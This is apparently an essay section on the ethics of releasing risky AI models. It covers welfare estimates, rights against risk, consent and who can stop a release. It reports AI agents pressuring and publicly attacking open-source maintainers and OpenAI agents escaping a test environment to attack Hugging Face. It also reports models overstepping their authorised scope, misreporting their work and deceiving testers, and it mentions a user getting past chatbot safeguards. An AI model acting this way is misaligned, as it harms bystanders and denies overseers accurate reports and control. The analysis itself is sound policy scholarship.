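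In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the death of a particular person arouses feelings that a statistical death does not. An often-cited example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 in donations. If identified victims attract more sympathy, reviewers might give too much weight to a harmed person they have read about and too little to people who die because a useful model is unavailable.

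This claim is about psychology, whereas the ex ante view is about which objections are justified. A 10% risk is 2,000 times as high as a risk of 1 in 20,000, however anyone feels about the people who face it.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of giving information about them. In a laboratory game, some participants lost their starting money, and those who kept theirs could share it. Donors knew recipients only by a number, and they gave more when the number had already been drawn than when it was still to be drawn. People also gave more to a fundraising appeal for a needy family's house when the letter said the charity had already selected the family than when it said the charity would do so later, although neither letter identified the family.

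*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports a better-known experiment with 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each received $5 for a survey and could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who saw a photograph and short description of a girl gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson about people's tendency to respond more to individuals. Among them, those shown the girl gave $1.36 and those shown the statistics gave $1.26, so the lesson narrowed the gap by making people less generous to the girl.

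Later evidence casts doubt on the effect. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, which accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation. The correlation was 0.10 for a single identified victim and −0.09 for identified groups. Maier and colleagues reanalysed these data and found moderate evidence that journals had favoured positive results. After correcting for this, they estimated the average correlation at 0.002.

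Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the photograph. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists the replication as a failure. Identification explained none of the variation in giving (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%), compared with about 6% in the original experiment. A 2005 study about sick children had 120 participants. Another team repeated it with 1,835 Americans and found no effect of naming and showing the children, and no difference between one child and a group of eight.

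Lee and Feeley left out Small and Loewenstein's experiments because the recipients were not victims in the usual sense, so the reanalysis provides little evidence on whether it matters that the recipient has already been chosen. *Helping one or helping many?* combines 95 samples with 13,259 participants and finds separate evidence of compassion fade, the tendency to help less as the number of victims grows. That tendency could lead a reviewer to give 500 victims much less than 500 times the attention of one.

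A reviewer therefore shouldn't dismiss a small group's objection as the result of a well-known bias. The reviewer can easily check whether sympathy is responsible for the judgement by removing the names and photographs, keeping the number of victims and the risk to each group the same, and seeing whether the judgement changes.

### A lawsuit over a suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI did not end the conversations even though its monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times,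 and that he got around its safeguards.

Nobody disputes that the conversations took place, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The dispute is over whether he would have lived without ChatGPT, or with a version that responded differently. His messages alone are not enough to settle this.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT has harmed, and some may have sought help because of ChatGPT.

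Before release, nobody could have named Adam Raine as a future victim, but a developer could have predicted that its users would include suicidal people and teenagers. The same 0.15% of the 10 million users in the invented case would be 15,000 people. If all 500 victims came from that group, each member would face a 1 in 30 risk and an expected loss of eight months. An average over all users would hide this, although a fair assessment must also include any larger benefits the group received.

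If the parents are right about the flagged messages, OpenAI could have identified their son as being in danger while he was still using the service. On Frick's account of stages, the company would then have owed him in particular a justification for each later response. The benefits to other users would be a weak defence, because OpenAI could have changed how the model treated him without taking it away from anyone else.

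### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress or sexualise people in photographs. Grok complied and posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

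That estimate does not show how many of the people were real or had consented. xAI's response is better evidence of a problem. In January 2026, it limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of her, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

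Before release, xAI could not have listed the victims, since almost anyone with a photograph online was at risk. But each request included the victim's photograph, so Grok could have detected that a real person was involved before it produced anything. Many victims had never used Grok, so the ex ante argument that everyone accepts a small risk in return for a larger benefit is weak for them, unless they benefited from Grok in some other way.

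There is also little to aggregate, because each image humiliates one person to amuse another, and a refusal would leave all of Grok's other uses intact. Even a full aggregationist should compare the release with the same release plus a filter, and the filtered release is clearly better. A model's large total benefits cannot justify a harm that the developer could remove while keeping almost all of those benefits.

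### Pressure on an open-source maintainer

During a 2026 test in the UK, an AI agent pressured an open-source maintainer, a person who looks after software that anyone can use and modify. The test is evidence that an agent can behave this way, but it does not establish how often agents would do so in ordinary use or how badly a real maintainer would suffer. It would therefore be wrong to treat the result as a known rate of harm in a welfare calculation.

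Something similar has happened outside a test. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, reported that an AI agent had published a post attacking him by name after he rejected its code. The post was public, but outsiders could not tell how much a person had directed the agent.

Human attackers have shown the damage such pressure can do. In 2024, a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The person who planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. He bore that pressure personally, and a successful attack could have exposed millions of computers.

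Maintainers are much easier to identify in advance than Adam Raine or the people in Grok's images, because their names usually appear beside the software. Suppose that 5,000 people maintain the projects most worth attacking. Like the 5,000 people in the invented case, they would face a far higher risk than other users, though nobody has shown that it is anywhere near 10%. A developer that found this behaviour before release could not claim that the danger was spread evenly. It could publish a warning to those maintainers and block agents from contacting them without human approval, and most users would lose nothing.

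## Deciding whether a favourable result permits deployment

A developer could choose a fair baseline, estimate carefully, release in stages and protect the groups most at risk, and still find that the world would probably be better with broad release than without the model. But most of the people who bear the remaining risk would never have agreed to it, and some philosophers think this can make the release wrong however large the total gain.

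### A claim against being put at risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for a good cause. Someone who breaks your leg violates your rights. Nozick asks how small the chance of breaking it must be before someone may take that risk without asking you. He doubts that the natural-rights tradition has a principled way to draw that line.

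David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. Suppose a stranger plays Russian roulette with a gun pointed at your head, and the chamber is empty. You are unhurt, but most people would say he has wronged you. Winning a large bet and giving the money to a hospital would not excuse him. On this view, a developer that releases a model with a 10% chance of safeguard failure must justify imposing that risk, even if the safeguards hold.

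The main difficulty is that nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a ten-mile drive there carries roughly a one-in-eight-million chance that somebody will die. If every such risk violated a right, nobody could permissibly drive or light a stove in a block of flats.

One response is that only risks above a certain size violate rights. This brings back Nozick's problem of where to draw the line, and many acts that each fall below it can still add up to a serious danger. Another response is that a person can infringe a right without acting wrongly if the reasons are good enough. A driver would then infringe pedestrians' rights permissibly, and might owe them compensation. But someone has to decide which reasons are good enough, and a developer will say that 70,000 expected years of healthy life is a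 very good reason.

Nozick would let a society forbid a risky activity if it compensated the people the ban disadvantages in ordinary life. His example is someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving when everyone else may drive. An AI company forbidden to release a dangerous model is not disadvantaged in this way, since hardly anyone else can release one either.

### Hansson's fair system of risks

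In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He allows an exception if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This test does not require separating small risks from large ones.

Driving can meet this condition. Other drivers endanger you, but you may drive too, and even if you never do, ambulances and deliveries reach you by road. A factory that poisons a village to supply a distant city does not meet it, however much the city gains. The factory would pass the Kaldor–Hicks criterion if the city could compensate the village, but Hansson's criterion requires the villagers themselves to benefit.

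To apply this to the invented release, suppose that the loss of 200,000 QALYs if the safeguards fail would be spread evenly across 50 million people, of whom only 10 million use the model. At a 10% chance of failure, each of the 50 million expects to lose about three and a half hours of healthy life. The users also expect to gain about 3.3 days each, so the release is to their advantage, but the other 40 million get nothing in return. The release still has an expected net gain of 70,000 QALYs, so it passes the welfare test, but taken by itself it fails Hansson's test.

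The developer could correct this by extending the benefits to the 40 million people, who together lose an expected 16,000 QALYs. Giving them about 18% of the expected benefits, perhaps through hospitals or better-protected banks, would offset that loss. The developer could also reduce their exposure with stronger safeguards.

A developer might object that Hansson judges a whole system, and that people who never use its model still gain from AI in other ways, just as a pedestrian gains from roads. This objection is convincing only if the developer can say which benefits reach the people exposed, and through whom. Otherwise, a developer could describe almost any risk as part of "modern technology", from which nearly everyone benefits.

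AI also lacks the reciprocity that makes driving seem fair. Most adults can impose the risks of driving on one another, but only a few companies can release a frontier model, and a farmer without internet access cannot impose a comparable risk on their shareholders. Releasing a model with ordinary risks and wide benefits could still meet Hansson's condition, because people need not exchange identical risks. Releasing a system that might kill everyone is harder to reconcile with that condition. If the long lives Bostrom describes were open to all, even a large risk could be to each person's expected advantage. But nobody has settled who would receive them, so nobody can yet call the arrangement equitable.

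### The taxi and the first nuclear test

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's timing model, thinks the leading AI companies are already taking risks they have no right to take. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a thought experiment in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives and a bridge starts to lift. You would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

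He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström points out three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, far more is at stake on both sides, and the taxi driver at least asks. He thinks all three make Altman's duty to hold back stronger than the driver's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI whose goals conflict with ours might take control and kill everyone.
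2. Developers can't show that the chance of this is small, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model may deceive its testers.
3. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
4. Anyone who exposes others to such a risk must first show that it is small.
5. The companies are therefore acting wrongly if they carry on.

The taxi example supports step 4 but is weak evidence about consent, because a comparative welfare test would also reject the jump, whether or not the driver asked first. The jump would save four people 20 minutes between them, while a 1% chance of four deaths is an expected loss of well over a year of life. Consent could change the decision only if the expected benefits outweighed the expected losses.

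Häggström compares OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to a report from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project exploded the first bomb in July 1945. OpenAI's report similarly concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but that more research was needed, and OpenAI still released the model.

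The comparison is flawed because the physicists' report is dated 1946, the year after the test. Its closing sentence therefore does not show what the people in charge had read when they went ahead. Even so, a small group accepted a risk on behalf of everyone, in secret and in wartime. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had set the limit on that risk at about three chances in a million, though other physicists disputed the story. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

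Häggström makes a similar calculation for AI. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. He also doesn't ask for zero risk, since even crossing a street could in principle start a chain of events that ends in a world war.

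The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He calls this the Faust parameter and puts his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not name a figure, but warns against applying one to each release separately. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

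He personally judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages, a figure that fits the whole course of AI development better than any single release. GPT-5 and its successors have come out without a catastrophe on that scale, which is some evidence about those models but very little about much stronger ones. The argument doesn't need a double-digit figure, though. If the burden of proof lies with the companies, their inability to show that the risk is small is enough.

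### Whether eight billion people can consent

In medicine, a patient may refuse a treatment for any reason. Hansson argued in 2006 that this model does not transfer to projects that affect whole populations. If each person can refuse, one objector can stop any road, dam or power station. If they can't, he thought the arrangement was not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

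Häggström accepts this and asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his criticism of Bostrom, he proposed that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No existing institution could collect such a vote. American voters could give or refuse permission to American companies, but they are a small minority of the people at risk.

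A majority vote also doesn't fully answer the objection about rights. If you have a claim against being endangered, your neighbours cannot give it up for you. But a vote can make the decision less arbitrary, because it gives the people who bear the risk the same say as those who profit from it. It would do this for a decision about whether to build superintelligence, but hardly for every new version of a chatbot.

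### Replies from the consequences

Consequentialists point out that withholding a model is also a decision made for people who were not asked, such as patients it would have saved. Bostrom illustrates this by comparing superintelligence to a risky heart operation for a patient who will die without it. The taxi passengers, however, are safe if the driver waits. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Häggström is about whether humanity is more like the patient or the passengers.

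The heart operation is an awkward example for Bostrom, though, because a surgeon asks the patient first, and nobody else dies if it goes wrong. Defenders of rights can add that a developer who lets people die does them a lesser wrong than one who kills them, or no wrong at all. That defence is weaker for a government that bans a release, because it would be actively stopping a willing company from helping patients who would gladly accept the risk to themselves.

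Someone who cares only about results may still want a strict rule against imposing risks. Suppose 100 developers each believe their release will gain 70,000 QALYs. 80 of them are right, but the other 20 releases will each lose 400,000. If all 100 go ahead, the total is a loss of 2.4 million QALYs. If a rule requires outside approval, and reviewers stop 15 of the bad releases but also 10 of the good ones, the total is a gain of 2.9 million. Blocking the good releases forgoes 700,000 QALYs, but the rule still leaves people 5.3 million QALYs better off than if each developer acted on its own calculation.

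The value of such a rule depends on how often developers are wrong about themselves. If only two of the 100 releases were bad, and the reviewers still stopped three quarters of the bad releases and one eighth of the good ones, the total would be higher without the reviewers.

### When the developer does the weighing

Estimates are likely to err in the developer's favour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Such commercial pressure can bias estimates even if nobody lies. In the invented case, suppose the developer has overstated users' gains by a factor of two and understated the chance of failure by the same factor. The true value of broad release is then 0.8 × 45,000 − 0.2 × 200,000, a loss of 4,000 QALYs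 instead of a gain of 70,000.

An outsider can't easily check the developer's numbers, but can look at how the developer reached them. Developers often assert benefits without estimating them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and completed computer tasks in about 47% less time than the previous model. To estimate a welfare gain from these measurements of the model, somebody would have to find out who does those tasks and what they do with the time they save.

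The developer also decides which tests to report. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very difficult task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, with OpenAI's filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out unrequested attacks far more often than Sol. Both results may be correct because the tasks were different, but a reader of the launch announcement would have expected the new model to do better in the simulations too.

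A developer that compares only releasing a model with withholding it leaves out any harm the model causes during internal use before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this, but those safeguards were absent during the test.

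The timing of the decision also matters. If a company has announced a date, signed up customers and begun the rollout before the last safety results arrive, those results can hardly have influenced the decision. A planned date alone doesn't prove that the company had already decided, since companies do miss planned dates. A record, written before the tests, of which results would stop the release is better evidence of whether the tests could affect the decision. If a company can't name any such result, its analysis was never going to change the decision. The developer in the invented case could commit to limited release if the estimated chance of failure exceeded 25%, and to withholding the system if it exceeded 67%.

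### Who can stop a release

Other people can correct a biased calculation only if they can see it and act on it. Current checks differ greatly in both respects.

| Check | What it covers | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal review | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards | Complete, but in the hands of OpenAI's leadership |
| Embedded evaluators | Questions agreed with OpenAI | None, though they can publish findings |
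| European Commission | Compliance and systemic risks in the EU | Can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| US state attorneys general | Breaches of state law | Only if a court agrees |

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. As OpenAI explained when it updated the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads separate reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and OpenAI has described the board's role as overseeing those decisions. So the people with the power to stop a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

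OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have long had to submit them to a regulator that can refuse permission to operate. When an AI company both writes and accepts the case, a careful reader can still find weak reasoning in it, but the document does not give anyone else a veto. A safety case also addresses only whether risk is within a fixed limit, not whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

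In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will assess the quality of the company's safety evaluations.

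Apollo and METR have real but limited access. The blogger thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and that METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, less than METR had proposed. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

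In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. The published terms support this criticism, although the researchers have a grievance against the company.

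An evaluator with employee-like access still could not block a release. The evaluator could embarrass the company, which may be enough to stop the release when customers and legislators are paying attention. All four organisations are examining risk, so nobody outside OpenAI is checking its claims about benefits. The closest thing to such a check is a second study that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027, on how test results inform the decision to release.

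ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law gives the European Commission firmer powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so these powers are best suited to models that a company can still withdraw.

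American states have less direct power. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has turned to older laws, suing OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, though these were not 80 separate attacks on other companies.

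Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The orders he wants matter much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. In Florida, the attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

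Under the nuisance claim, a judge would make a kind of welfare comparison. California argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. The judge would hear evidence from both sides and have no stake in the answer. But the ruling would come after the harm had happened and would concern testing practices, and the judge would have no obvious expertise in predicting what the next model will do.

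### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case so far of a review stopping a frontier release was a company's internal review. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

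Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. It would also carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from being lazy, but OpenAI's public explanation was that the model had failed to meet a standard. The explanation included no estimate of what users would gain from the model or lose by waiting.

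A comparative welfare test could have given a different answer. Suppose the hypothetical developer has already made its model broadly available. A new version would gain 120,000 QALYs instead of 100,000 if its safeguards held, but would raise the chance of failure from 10% to 15%. Its expected value is 0.85 × 120,000 − 0.15 × 200,000 = 72,000 QALYs, compared with 70,000 for the old version, so it passes the test. A rule that no version may be more likely to fail than the last would block it.

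The two methods agree once the developer considers repairing the new version before deploying it. If a few weeks of work would bring the chance of failure back to 10%, the repaired version is worth 88,000 QALYs, and waiting is best unless the delay loses more than 16,000 QALYs. OpenAI did something similar. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company kept the same underlying model and planned to retrain it to behave better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

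The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 is hard for outsiders to check. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may well have been an improvement on the shelved version. Without a published figure for the standard, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI had changed it.
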